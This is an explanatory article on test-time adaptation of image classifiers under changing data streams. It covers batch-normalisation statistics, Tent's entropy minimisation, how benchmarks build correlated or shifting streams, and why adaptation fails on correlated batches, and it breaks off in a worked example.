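# Adapting neural networks to test data that changes over time

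## Changing test streams and test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a trained neural network while it is deployed, using only the unlabeled inputs that the network has to classify anyway. The source model is the network as it was when training ended, and the test stream is the ordered sequence of inputs it receives afterwards. Networks tend to lose accuracy when their inputs stop resembling the training data, and a system in use often cannot wait for someone to collect and label new examples.

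The usual example is a camera in a car. Suppose a network learned to recognise cars, pedestrians and bicycles from pictures of dry, bright roads. The car sets out on a motorway in sunshine, runs into rain, and later leaves the motorway for a town centre. The rain changes how every object looks, by lowering contrast, adding reflections and leaving drops on the lens, but it doesn't change what the object is. The town changes the mix of objects, since nearly everything on the motorway was a car and now there are people and bicycles too, but a car still looks much like it did on the motorway.

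### What can change in a stream

Most supervised learning assumes that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and that no sample carries information about the next. A well-shuffled photo collection comes close to this, but images recorded in order during a drive do not. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) writes the difference as a change from $P(x,y)$ to $P(x,y\mid t)$, a distribution that depends on the time $t$.

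The standard names for distribution shifts come from splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into factors. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, takes this approach. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Rain is the usual example. In label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while $p(x\mid y)$, how each class looks, stays the same, as when a car moves from a motorway into town.

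Label shift changes the best answer for an ambiguous input, even though each class looks the same as before. For example, a pedestrian might be twice as likely as a car to produce a particular distant blur. On a motorway with 99 cars to every pedestrian, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the blur is a car, but on a street with equal numbers of both, the odds are 2 to 1 that it is a pedestrian.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the correct answer for a given input changes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of road-surface features that indicate "safe" in dry weather but "unsafe" in wet weather. Unlabelled inputs look the same before and after a pure concept shift, so test-time adaptation cannot use them to detect or correct it. The survey also lists conditional shift, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of a class changes, as when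 the "car" class is mostly sedans in training and mostly trucks in use. Real streams don't always fit neatly into these categories, but most of the literature addresses covariate shift.

The speed of a shift also matters. A gradual shift happens in many small steps and an abrupt shift in one large one. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) illustrates gradual shift with weather that goes from sunny to cloudy to rainy, and abrupt shift with a car's camera that is suddenly overexposed when the car leaves a tunnel.

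Temporal correlation is the tendency of neighbouring samples to share a class or a scene. At 30 frames a second, a batch of 64 consecutive frames covers about two seconds, and two seconds of motorway may contain nothing but cars. The classes are therefore unbalanced within a batch, even if they might balance out over a whole day. This makes temporal correlation a kind of label shift on a very short time scale. Gong and colleagues give an example outside driving, sensors that record human activity, where a fall lasts a moment and sleep lasts for hours.

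### The adaptation loop

Nearly all methods that update the network follow the same cycle.

1. At time $t$ a batch $x_t$ of unlabelled inputs arrives, often 64 images.
2. The network, with its current parameters $\theta_t$, predicts a class for each input. These predictions are final, and evaluations score them.
3. The method computes a loss $L(x_t;\theta_t)$ that needs no labels, for example a measure of how unsure the predictions are.
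4. One gradient step changes some of the parameters: $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_t;\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\theta_0$ is the source model.
5. The system discards the batch and waits for the next one.

An update can therefore help only with later batches, and only if they resemble the batch that produced it. The loop also has no built-in way to recover from a bad update. Such an update changes the parameters that produce the next predictions, and those predictions determine the next update.

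*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) classifies adaptation methods by the data they need. Fine-tuning needs labels for the new data. Domain adaptation needs the training data and the new inputs at the same time. Test-time training needs no labels during use, but it changes the original training so that the network also learns an auxiliary task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and it keeps training on that task afterwards. The loop above needs only a trained network and the new inputs, so it suits a company that received a model without its training data.

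The task resembles continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and should not forget the early ones. The main difference is that ordinary continual learning provides correct labels for every task, while test-time adaptation uses the network's own outputs in their place. An update in continual learning may be badly balanced, but it is based on correct labels. Maharana and colleagues list further differences. Continual learning usually allows many passes over each task, a store of old examples for replay, and often a signal that a new task has begun, whereas test-time adaptation typically gets a single pass and no such signal. Although the definition of test-time adaptation rules out replay, some methods do keep a small store of recent test inputs.

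Forgetting also means something different in the two fields. A continual learner forgets an earlier task, while an adapted network loses the general competence that the source model had when its developers tested it before release. The harm may therefore show only when conditions return to normal, such as when bad weather clears.

### Batch normalisation and the choice of statistics

Many methods adjust the network's batch normalisation layers. A convolutional network turns each image into a set of channels, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. These values also depend on the image's brightness and contrast, among other things. Batch normalisation puts every channel on a common scale.

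For a batch of $B$ images and channels of height $H$ and width $W$, write $F_{b,c,h,w}$ for the response of channel $c$ in image $b$ at position $(h,w)$. The layer computes a mean and a variance for each channel,

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}F_{b,c,h,w},\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}\left(F_{b,c,h,w}-\mu_c\right)^2,$$

and then normalises, scales and offsets each response:

$$\hat F_{b,c,h,w}=\beta_c+\gamma_c\,\frac{F_{b,c,h,w}-\mu_c}{s_c},\qquad\text{where } s_c=\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}\,.$$

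The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ during training, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the layer to speed up training. During training, the layer computes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ from each batch. After training, it uses fixed averages of these over the training data, called the source statistics, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically".

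Rain makes the source statistics wrong. Suppose a channel had a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in training, and rain reduces these to 0.5 and 0.25. A strong response in the rain, say 0.75, becomes $(0.75-2.0)/1.0=-1.25$ when normalized with the source statistics, and the next layer receives it as a weak one. If it is normalized with the mean and variance of the rainy batch instead, it becomes $(0.75-0.5)/0.25=+1$, the same value a response of 3.0 would have given on a dry day.

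Two papers turned this into methods that need no gradients or labels. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes computing the statistics from the current test batch, known as batch statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) keeps the source statistics as a prior and combines them with those of the test batch.

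Using batch statistics instead of source statistics can greatly reduce error. Wang, Fink and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small corrupted photographs, presenting 15 kinds of corruption in sequence. Average error fell from 43.5% with source statistics to 20.4% with batch statistics, with every weight unchanged. It fell from 72.3% to 28.1% on images with Gaussian noise, but only from 9.3% to 8.4% on images that differed only in brightness, where the source model already did well.

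The prediction for one image now depends on the other images in its batch, a drawback that Ioffe and Szegedy had avoided by freezing the statistics. The invented calculation above also assumed that the drop from 2.0 to 0.5 came from the weather. A channel's mean can also move because the batch happens to contain different objects, and the formula does not distinguish between the two causes.

### Entropy minimisation and Tent

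Tent, short for test entropy, adds a gradient step to batch statistics, and later methods use it so often as a starting point or a baseline that it serves as the reference algorithm of the field. Its loss is the Shannon entropy of the prediction,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares.

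Let the network assign 0.6 to car, 0.3 to pedestrian and 0.1 to bicycle. With natural logarithms,

$$H=0.6(0.511)+0.3(1.204)+0.1(2.303)\approx 0.90,$$

against a maximum of $\log 3\approx 1.10$. If an update moves the prediction to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy drops to about 0.38. The slope of the entropy gives the direction of that move. With respect to the raw score of class $c$, before the network turns scores into probabilities, the derivative is $-p_c(\log p_c+H)$, so a descent step on the scores raises a class only if its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, here 0.41. The score for car goes up and the other two go down. Nothing in the formula refers to the true class, and if the object was a pedestrian the same step makes the network more certain of its mistake.

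The case for using entropy as the loss is therefore statistical. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues showed that, on damaged images, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct, and that heavier damage raises entropy. Their evidence that lowering entropy also lowers the true loss is weaker. Across 75 combinations of damage type and severity, both fell for most points, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

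Before the stream starts, Tent discards the source statistics and freezes every parameter except the scales $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ of the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the total. For each batch, it computes batch statistics layer by layer during the forward pass, outputs its predictions, and takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of those predictions over the batch. The statistics affect the current batch's predictions, but the updated $\gamma$ and $\beta$ take effect only from the next batch.

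Tent updates so few parameters because the weights are all that remains of the training data, and changing them freely could destroy what the network has learned. When the same group let Tent update the whole network, it never did better than the source model. Using batches also helps prevent harmful updates. For a single image, the loss can be minimized trivially by giving all probability to the class that is already most likely. Sharing parameters across many images makes this shortcut harder, though not impossible.

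On CIFAR-10-C in 2020, the source model had 40.8% error. Batch statistics reduced this to 17.3% and Tent to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the statistics. In that comparison, Tent went through the test images once before predicting anything, which a live stream does not allow. On ImageNet-C, a larger benchmark of the same kind, Tent had 44.0% error when it predicted as the batches arrived and 42.3% when it adapted first, compared with 49.9% for batch statistics alone.

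Tent did not help in every case. It raised the error of a network trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when the network was tested on photographs of house numbers. The experiments also shuffled the test images, which matters more for driving because a car's camera records frames in order. Gong and colleagues later tested Tent on consecutive driving frames with rendered rain and measured 39.6% error, compared with 12.3% for the unadapted source model.

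### Four settings

Much of the confusion about which method works comes from comparing results on different kinds of stream. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) classify streams by whether the test distribution changes over time and whether neighbouring samples are correlated. "Distribution" here refers mainly to how the inputs look, while a temporary excess of one class counts as correlation.

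| | Independent samples | Correlated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution stays fixed | Fully test-time adaptation: rainy frames in shuffled order | Non-i.i.d. test-time adaptation: rainy frames in the order of the drive |
| Distribution changes | Continual test-time adaptation: shuffled sunny frames, then shuffled rainy ones | Practical test-time adaptation: the drive as the camera recorded it |

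The "fully" in fully test-time adaptation means that the method needs no training data and no change to training, not that it copes with every stream. This setting, which includes Tent, is the easiest of the four. Wang, Fink and colleagues introduced the continual setting, in which conditions follow one another and the network is not told when one ends. The samples within each condition are still independent, so a method can score well without ever being tested on a run of similar samples, such as two seconds of only cars. In the non-i.i.d. setting of Gong and colleagues, the samples arrive in a realistic order, but conditions such as the weather never change.

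Yuan and colleagues combined the two because they occur together in real use. Besides driving, they mention a surveillance camera, which records more people after working hours as daylight fades. Their setting is more practical than the other three, though its main test streams are still simulated with benchmark images. The two questions also don't cover every stream. Maharana and colleagues describe conditions that return after an absence, conditions that last for irregular lengths of time, and single batches that mix several conditions.

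## How benchmarks simulate a changing stream

Researchers build most test streams from still photographs. They take a labelled test set, corrupt the images with software, and choose the order in which the network receives them. They use the labels only for scoring. Papers often describe the order in only a few lines of an appendix, although changing it can shift a method's measured error on the same images by more than 20 percentage points.

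### The images

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the standard datasets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted copies of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are very small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-100-C does the same for 100 classes, and ImageNet-C for 50,000 larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image appears with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

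A corruption never changes the label, so these datasets isolate covariate shift. All 15 corruptions are applied to the same photographs, so a stream that runs through all of CIFAR-10-C shows the network every photograph 15 times, which no recording does. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs had an error of 43.2% for brightness and 96.6% for contrast at the highest severity.

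Papers that report results on ImageNet-C may use different amounts of it. Earlier work usually took 5,000 images per corruption, or five per class, while Li and colleagues used all 50,000. The number of images limits how researchers can order the classes, as the streams below show.

DomainNet tests networks on differences in how people depict things, rather than on damage added by software. It has about 0.6 million images in 345 classes, split into six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. Yuan and colleagues trained a network on one domain and then streamed the other five in alphabetical order. Over all six choices of training domain, the unadapted networks averaged 72.7% error, with 57.5% on real photographs and 91.9% on quick drawings. The gaps between domains are much wider than most weather would cause, so DomainNet is a hard test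 but a poor simulation of how a camera's images change during a day.

### How one condition gives way to the next

Benchmarks usually follow the continual stream of Wang, Fink and colleagues, in which the type of corruption changes while severity (always 5), domain length and class balance stay fixed. On CIFAR-10-C, each domain lasts 10,000 images, or 157 batches of 64. At 30 frames a second, that would be five and a half minutes of video per domain and 83 minutes for the whole stream, much less than a camera would normally run.

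The order of the corruptions is arbitrary, but it can affect any method that carries information from one domain to the next. Yuan and colleagues tested ten orders on a version of the stream with correlated classes. Normalisation with batch statistics, which carries nothing over, had an average error of 75.2%, the same as in the default order. Their own method, RoTTA, which adapts on a small memory of past samples, averaged 26.2%, compared with 25.2% in the order used for its headline result. The difference is small, but some papers claim improvements of about that size.

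Wang, Fink and colleagues also made a gradual version, in which the severity climbs from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the type of corruption changes, so that the switch comes between two mildly damaged images. The severities in one cycle (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) average about 2.8, so a method will tend to have lower error on this stream simply because the images are less damaged. This makes a comparison with the abrupt stream weak evidence that gradual change is easier to follow.

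*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) to test adaptation over much longer periods. CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image and weakens one while it strengthens the other. It pairs the severities so that the accuracy of an unadapted network stays roughly constant. A stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as one pass through ImageNet-C at a single severity. Because the difficulty holds steady, a lasting rise in error suggests that the adaptation itself is the cause. Nearly all the methods that Press and colleagues tested eventually did worse than no adaptation. The classes still arrive in random order.

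In the middle of a CCC transition, each image combines both conditions. *BECoTTA* (Lee, Yoon and Hwang, 2024) instead keeps each image in one domain, such as one kind of weather, and mixes images from the two neighbouring domains around the boundary. This difference affects normalisation statistics, because a batch from a BECoTTA boundary contains two separate groups of images, and an average over them may not be representative of either.

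Equal domain lengths are also unrealistic. A learning rate may suit domains of 157 batches but fail on domains of ten, and a stream with equal lengths cannot reveal this. *DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies how long domains last and repeats them at irregular intervals. *ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the repeats. If fog appears only once, a method can forget it afterwards without any loss in accuracy, but a later visit shows whether the method has kept anything useful or has deteriorated in the meantime. Wang, Fink and colleagues had already tried a small version of this on real driving photographs, repeating a cycle of fog, night, rain and snow ten times.

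*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method SAR, drops the assumption that a batch has only one condition. Its mixed stream shuffles the 15 corruptions together, so a batch of 64 holds about four images of each. The stream is stationary because the overall mixture never changes, but no single mean and variance fits the batch. A separate test supplies one image at a time, so a method has to estimate from a single image everything it would normally average over a batch.

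### Correlated classes

The designs above mainly vary what *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls the global changes in a stream. To add temporal correlation, researchers usually leave the images unchanged and change the order in which the classes appear, with shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

A draw from this distribution is a random set of shares that add up to 1. One number, the concentration $\delta$ (written $\gamma$, $\alpha$ or $\xi$ in some papers), controls how uneven the shares tend to be. When $\delta$ is large, the shares are nearly equal, and when it is close to zero, one share is close to 1.

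Li and colleagues apply it in the most direct way. They cut each corruption into several periods and draw a new set of class shares for each period. Write $p_1,\dots,p_K$ for the shares of the $K$ classes in one period. The sum of their squares is the chance that two random draws from that period have the same class, which makes it a natural measure of correlation. For a Dirichlet draw with equal concentrations,

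$$\mathbb E[p_k^2]=\frac{\delta(\delta+1)}{K\delta\,(K\delta+1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K p_k^2\Big]=\frac{\delta+1}{K\delta+1}.$$

Yuan and colleagues used $\delta=0.1$ as their default on every dataset. With 10 classes, the formula gives $1.1/2=0.55$. The inverse, about 1.8, is the effective number of classes, meaning the number of equally common classes that would give the same result. With 100 classes, the formula gives $1.1/11=0.10$, or 10 effective classes, and 1,000 classes give about 92 effective classes. The same setting therefore produces a stream of one or two classes at a time on CIFAR-10-C and a fairly varied stream on ImageNet-C. CIFAR-100-C would need a $\delta$ of about 0.008 to reach 0.55.

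For small $\delta$ the effective number of classes is close to $K\delta+1$, so matching $K\delta$ across datasets makes more sense than matching $\delta$. Li and colleagues published results for four concentrations that can be used to check this. Each cell below gives the effective number of classes from the formula, the error with batch statistics, and, in brackets, the error of the unadapted source model.

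| $\delta$ | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 classes: 52.2% (43.6%) | 10 classes: 47.1% (46.0%) | 92 classes: 72.8% (82.1%) |
| 0.01 | 1.1 classes: 70.8% (43.9%) | 2.0 classes: 76.5% (46.7%) | 11 classes: 78.1% (82.2%) |
| 0.001 | 1.0 classes: 74.0% (43.6%) | 1.1 classes: 90.4% (46.7%) | 2.0 classes: 91.4% (82.4%) |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 classes: 74.6% (44.2%) | 1.0 classes: 93.3% (47.1%) | 1.1 classes: 97.2% (81.5%) |

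At $\delta=0.1$, batch statistics do harm on CIFAR-10-C, make almost no difference on CIFAR-100-C and help on ImageNet-C. The formula accounts for much of this apparent disagreement, so that row alone does not show that batch statistics cope with correlation better on larger datasets. With about two effective classes, batch statistics are worse than the source model on all three datasets, and with 10 or 11 they roughly match it or beat it. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the formula cannot predict the size of the damage.

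Li and colleagues let the class frequencies change several times within each corruption. They were responding to the stream used by ODS, a 2023 adaptation method, in which class frequencies and image conditions change only at the same moments. They argue that a car that stops at a traffic light encounters a new mix of objects in the same weather, so the mix should change more often than the conditions.

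### One concentration, two constructions

Yuan and colleagues instead divide a domain into time slots and, for each class, use the same distribution to draw the share of its images that goes into each slot. The table shows an invented draw for 300 images in three classes.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 |
| Pedestrians | 1 | 14 | 85 | 100 |
| Bicycles | 75 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
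| Length of slot | 166 | 42 | 92 | 300 |

Here each row follows a Dirichlet draw, whereas in the stream of Li and colleagues each column would. Drawing by row preserves the class totals, so the domain as a whole stays balanced and the network sees every image exactly once. But the slots have unequal lengths, and two classes may land in the same slot by chance, as cars and bicycles do here. The formula above applies to shares drawn per period and is only a rough guide for shares drawn per class.

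The per-class construction is more common. *Resilient Practical Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses it with $\delta=0.1$ and as many slots as classes. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets the number of slots to the number of classes or the number of batches, whichever is smaller. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of a network trained on images with captions, follows the same scheme. Yuan and colleagues repeat the draw after each change of domain, so the class that dominates early in the fog images may not dominate early in the snow images.

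The order of images within a slot also matters. The 2024 and 2025 papers shuffle them, so slot 1 in the example would mix cars and bicycles. Yuan and colleagues describe splitting each class, assigning the parts to slots and joining the slots, but don't mention shuffling. If the parts stay whole, the network receives 90 cars in a row and then 75 bicycles, and most batches of 64 in that stretch contain a single class.

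The published errors fit this reading. Yuan's group and Li's group share members, and their two papers use the same network design on CIFAR-10-C, the same order of corruptions, the same batch size and the same $\delta$ of 0.1. The source model has nearly the same error in both (43.5% and 43.6%). Using batch statistics, however, gives 75.2% error on the per-class stream and 52.2% on the per-period one. The first figure is close to the 74.6% that Li and colleagues measured at $\delta=0.0001$, where a period contains practically one class. Blocks of a single class would explain the match, but neither paper tests this. Whatever the explanation, a paper that reports only $\delta=0.1$ doesn't specify which stream it used, and the error differs by 23 points between the two.

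In the extreme case, the stream is sorted by class, with every image of one class before any image of the next. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* and *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) both treat this as the limit of the Dirichlet scheme as the concentration goes to zero. This is correct if each class's images stay together within a slot, but not if the slot is shuffled. At zero concentration, each class falls entirely into one random slot, and shuffling mixes any classes that share a slot. With ten classes and ten slots, the chance that a given class shares its slot with no other is $0.9^9$, or about 39%.

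Sorting also produces less correlation than it seems to when classes are small. The usual subset of ImageNet-C has five images per class for each corruption, too few to divide among slots, so *Resilient Practical Test-Time Adaptation* sorts it by class. A batch of 64 from that stream still contains about 13 classes, whereas it would contain two or three if all 50,000 images were sorted the same way. Yuan and colleagues found that most methods improved with larger batches on a correlated stream, which they attribute to each batch containing more classes.

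Researchers can make batches imbalanced without adding continuity over time by restricting which classes each batch contains. In one of its tests, the von Mises-Fisher paper fills a batch from a random subset of classes. This limits how many classes can appear in the batch but doesn't require the next batch to resemble it. *AdapTable* (2024), which deals with tabular data rather than images, instead redraws the class probabilities for every sample from a Dirichlet distribution that depends on the previous step.

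*DPCore* applies the concentration parameter $\delta$ to domains instead of classes. A small $\delta$ keeps most of a domain together in one stretch, while a large $\delta$ scatters it over many slots, so the stream switches between conditions quickly. In the papers on correlated classes, by contrast, a large $\delta$ means an easy, well-mixed stream.

### Streams that come in a natural order

In all of these designs, a run of 64 car images shows 64 different cars. They vary in colour, angle and background, so a network that mistakes one for a lorry may still recognise the next. In a video, 64 frames can show the same car against the same background and in the same light, so a mistake on one frame is likely to recur on the next. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that similarity of class is only one kind of correlation and that their method still needs to be tested in real scenarios.

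*ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra et al., 2025) measured how much this omission matters by taking a correlated CIFAR-10-C stream and duplicating images within each batch to imitate a video clip. The source model's error stayed at 44.1%, as it must if the images are equally hard. Error rose from 75.4% to 78.7% for normalisation with batch statistics and from 75.3% to 85.1% for Tent. RoTTA, which was built for correlated classes, went from 27.6% to 66.8%, losing most of its advantage once the images themselves repeated. Exact copies are harsher than real video, where an object turns and moves, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

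For a more realistic test, the same group built a benchmark called Inherent Temporal Dependencies (ITD) from TrackingNet, a collection of videos in which boxes mark an object's position. From every fifth frame, they cut out a square around the object, slightly larger than the box, and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. The resulting sequence of images of one object is called a tracklet. ITD has more than 220,000 images of over 23,000 objects in 21 classes, with half for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing. Software still corrupts the images, at severity 5 in the main tests, but the corruption stays consistent throughout a tracklet.

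The group then compared three streams, each with a single type of corruption so that changes in corruption could not affect the results. The first takes one frame from each tracklet in shuffled order, which makes it effectively an i.i.d. stream. The second presents whole tracklets in random order. The third presents whole tracklets grouped by class, with a concentration of 0.0001, which for 21 classes means almost one class at a time. The table gives average errors for a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network that had 9.4% error on uncorrupted test images. SHOT-IM makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the predictions as a whole spread over the classes.

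| | Single frames, shuffled | Whole tracklets, random order | Whole tracklets, grouped by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 46.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| RoTTA | 53.4% | 51.3% | 79.3% |

The source model has 62.4% error on the shuffled (i.i.d.) frames, and since it never changes, the order of the stream cannot affect its predictions. All three methods improve on it when the frames are shuffled. On whole tracklets, Tent and SHOT-IM have error near 95.2%, the rate for random guessing among 21 equally common classes. The method that was best on the shuffled frames is now the worst, even though the classes of successive tracklets are still independent. RoTTA does worse than no adaptation only when the tracklets are grouped by class. The tracklet averages omit motion blur, but omitting it from the first column too would change the figures by less than a percentage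 point.

It is less clear how strongly the tracklets were correlated. The totals imply about ten images per object, so a batch of 64 would cover six or seven objects. The paper's appendix, however, describes a tracklet as 64 frames that fill exactly one batch. The collapse of Tent and SHOT-IM would be more surprising if each batch covered six or seven objects than if it contained a single tracklet.

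Alhuwaider and colleagues also vary the severity within a tracklet, to imitate a lens going in and out of focus or intermittent rain. On randomly ordered tracklets, RoTTA's average error over six corruptions was 40.0%, compared with 57.0% for the same six at constant severity. The lower error doesn't show that fluctuation helps adaptation, because some of the frames are less damaged, as in the CIFAR streams with rising and falling severities.

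ITD contains real motion, but each picture is a crop around one object, and the weather is an image filter. Driving data keep the whole scene. Gong and colleagues tested Tent on driving frames with rendered rain, which preserve the sequence of traffic but not the way a shower builds up and passes. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset recorded in a driving simulator. Its sequences include both sudden and continuous changes in cloud, rain, fog, time of day, and the density of vehicles and pedestrians. Because a simulator produces every frame, the researchers can set each of these conditions and label the result exactly, and the objects, background and light all carry over from one frame to the next. However, the streets are artificial. A network trained on real photographs would have to cope with the difference between rendered and real images as well as the changing weather,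 so tests on SHIFT normally begin with a network trained on the simulator's own clear daytime scenes.

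## Why adaptation fails on correlated batches

Methods that work well on shuffled images often do far worse than the source model when the stream consists of grouped classes or consecutive frames. In 2022, Gong and colleagues traced this to two causes. A run of similar images biases the batch statistics, which worsens predictions for the current batch even if no weights change. It also biases the gradient of the unlabelled loss, so the resulting weight updates worsen predictions for later batches.

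### Normalisation removes the class

Suppose a single feature channel separates two classes. Class A has a mean of +1, class B has a mean of −1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The training data contained equal numbers of each, so the source mean is 0, and the classifier labels an image A if its normalised value is above 0. Bad weather then adds 3 to every value. A now has a mean of 4 and B a mean of 2, but normalising with the source statistics keeps the boundary at 0, so the classifier labels practically everything A.

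Batch statistics move the boundary to the mean of the batch. If a share $\pi$ of a large batch belongs to A, that mean is $3+\pi-(1-\pi)=2+2\pi$. It lies $2(1-\pi)$ below the mean of A, or $4(1-\pi)$ standard deviations. The shares of each class on the wrong side are therefore

$$\text{A labelled as B}=\Phi\big(-4(1-\pi)\big),\qquad \text{B labelled as A}=\Phi(-4\pi),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

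| Share of A in the batch | Boundary before the shift is added | A labelled as B | Batch error, batch statistics | Batch error, source statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 11.5% | 8.1% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 34.5% | 31.0% | 10% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With a balanced batch, the error is 2.3%, the same as the source model's error in good weather, so adaptation corrects the shift completely. When 90% of the batch is A, the layer subtracts 3.8 from every value, of which 3 comes from the weather and 0.8 from the excess of A. When the whole batch is A, the subtraction removes the class difference entirely, so the label depends on minor variation among the A images.

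The batch variance is also wrong. The channel's standard deviation was about 1.12 over the training data, because the two classes lie far apart, but it is 0.5 in a batch of only A. An A image one standard deviation below its class average therefore reaches the next layer with a value of −1, which was typical of B in training.

Whether batch statistics are still worth using depends on the size of the shift. On a stream that alternates between batches with 90% A and batches with 90% B, batch statistics give 31% error whatever the shift. Source statistics give 2.3% error without a shift and 50% with a shift of 3, and the two methods have equal error at a shift of about 1.15. When each batch contains a single class, batch statistics do no better than chance, and no shift of this kind can make the source model do worse than chance over the whole stream.

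Results published by Gong and colleagues in 2022 fit this account. They tested ResNet-18 networks on batches of 64, with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1 for the correlated streams. On CIFAR-10-C, the source model had 42.3% error on both shuffled and correlated images. Replacing the source statistics with batch statistics alone lowered the error to 21.6% on shuffled images but raised it to 73.4% on correlated ones.

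In their results for single corruptions, the source model's error ranged from 8.5% for brightness to 75.3% for impulse noise, but with batch statistics the error was between 68.7% and 78.9% for every corruption. It rose from 8.5% to 68.7% for brightness, but only from 74.0% to 77.2% for Gaussian noise. Most of the error on this stream came from the mix of classes in the batch, and the type of corruption mattered little.

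On CIFAR-100-C, where the same concentration leaves more classes in each batch, correlation raised the error with batch statistics from 46.6% to 65.0%, about the same as the source model's 66.6%. On ImageNet-C, which the group sorted by class, the error rose from 76.0% to 96.9%, above the source model's 86.1%.

Normalisation explains nearly all of the failure in these experiments, and updating the weights added little. Tent had 76.4% error on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, three points more than batch statistics alone, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs. On the sorted ImageNet-C stream, Tent and batch statistics alone had the same error. CoTTA, which Wang, Fink and colleagues designed for streams of changing conditions, had 75.5% error on CIFAR-10-C.

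The group also used three recorded streams, and using batch statistics hurt performance on all of them. KITTI supplied the rainy driving frames described earlier, each cropped to its largest object. HARTH contains accelerometer readings from people going about their day, and ExtraSensory contains readings from people's smartphones.

| Stream | Source model | Batch statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
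| KITTI with rain | 12.3% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
| HARTH | 62.6% | 68.6% | 64.1% |
| ExtraSensory | 50.2% | 56.0% | 56.0% |

Adaptation does the most harm on KITTI, where the source model had the least to gain from it. On HARTH, Tent's gradient steps seem to have recovered some of the accuracy lost because of the statistics, although the source model's error there varied by 8.5 points between training runs.

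### How the loss favours a single class

A network that assigns every image to class A with complete confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, on any batch. Gradient descent does not normally reach this solution on a balanced batch, because images of different classes push the shared parameters in opposite directions. That opposition disappears when consecutive images all come from one class.

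A two-class example shows how. Write $z$ for the log-odds of class A, so that the network gives A the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p),$$

so a descent step raises $z$ if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. Let every A image have $z=+2$ and every B image $z=-2$, which means that the network is right each time with 88% confidence. Adaptation changes only an offset $b$, which the network adds to $z$ for every image, much as Tent changes the offsets of the normalisation layers.

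In a balanced batch the contributions cancel and $b$ stays at 0. In a batch of only A, the first descent step raises $b$ by 0.21 times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to keep the example short, $b$ reaches 1.7 after 12 such batches and passes 2 after 16. B images then have a positive $z$, and the network labels them A.

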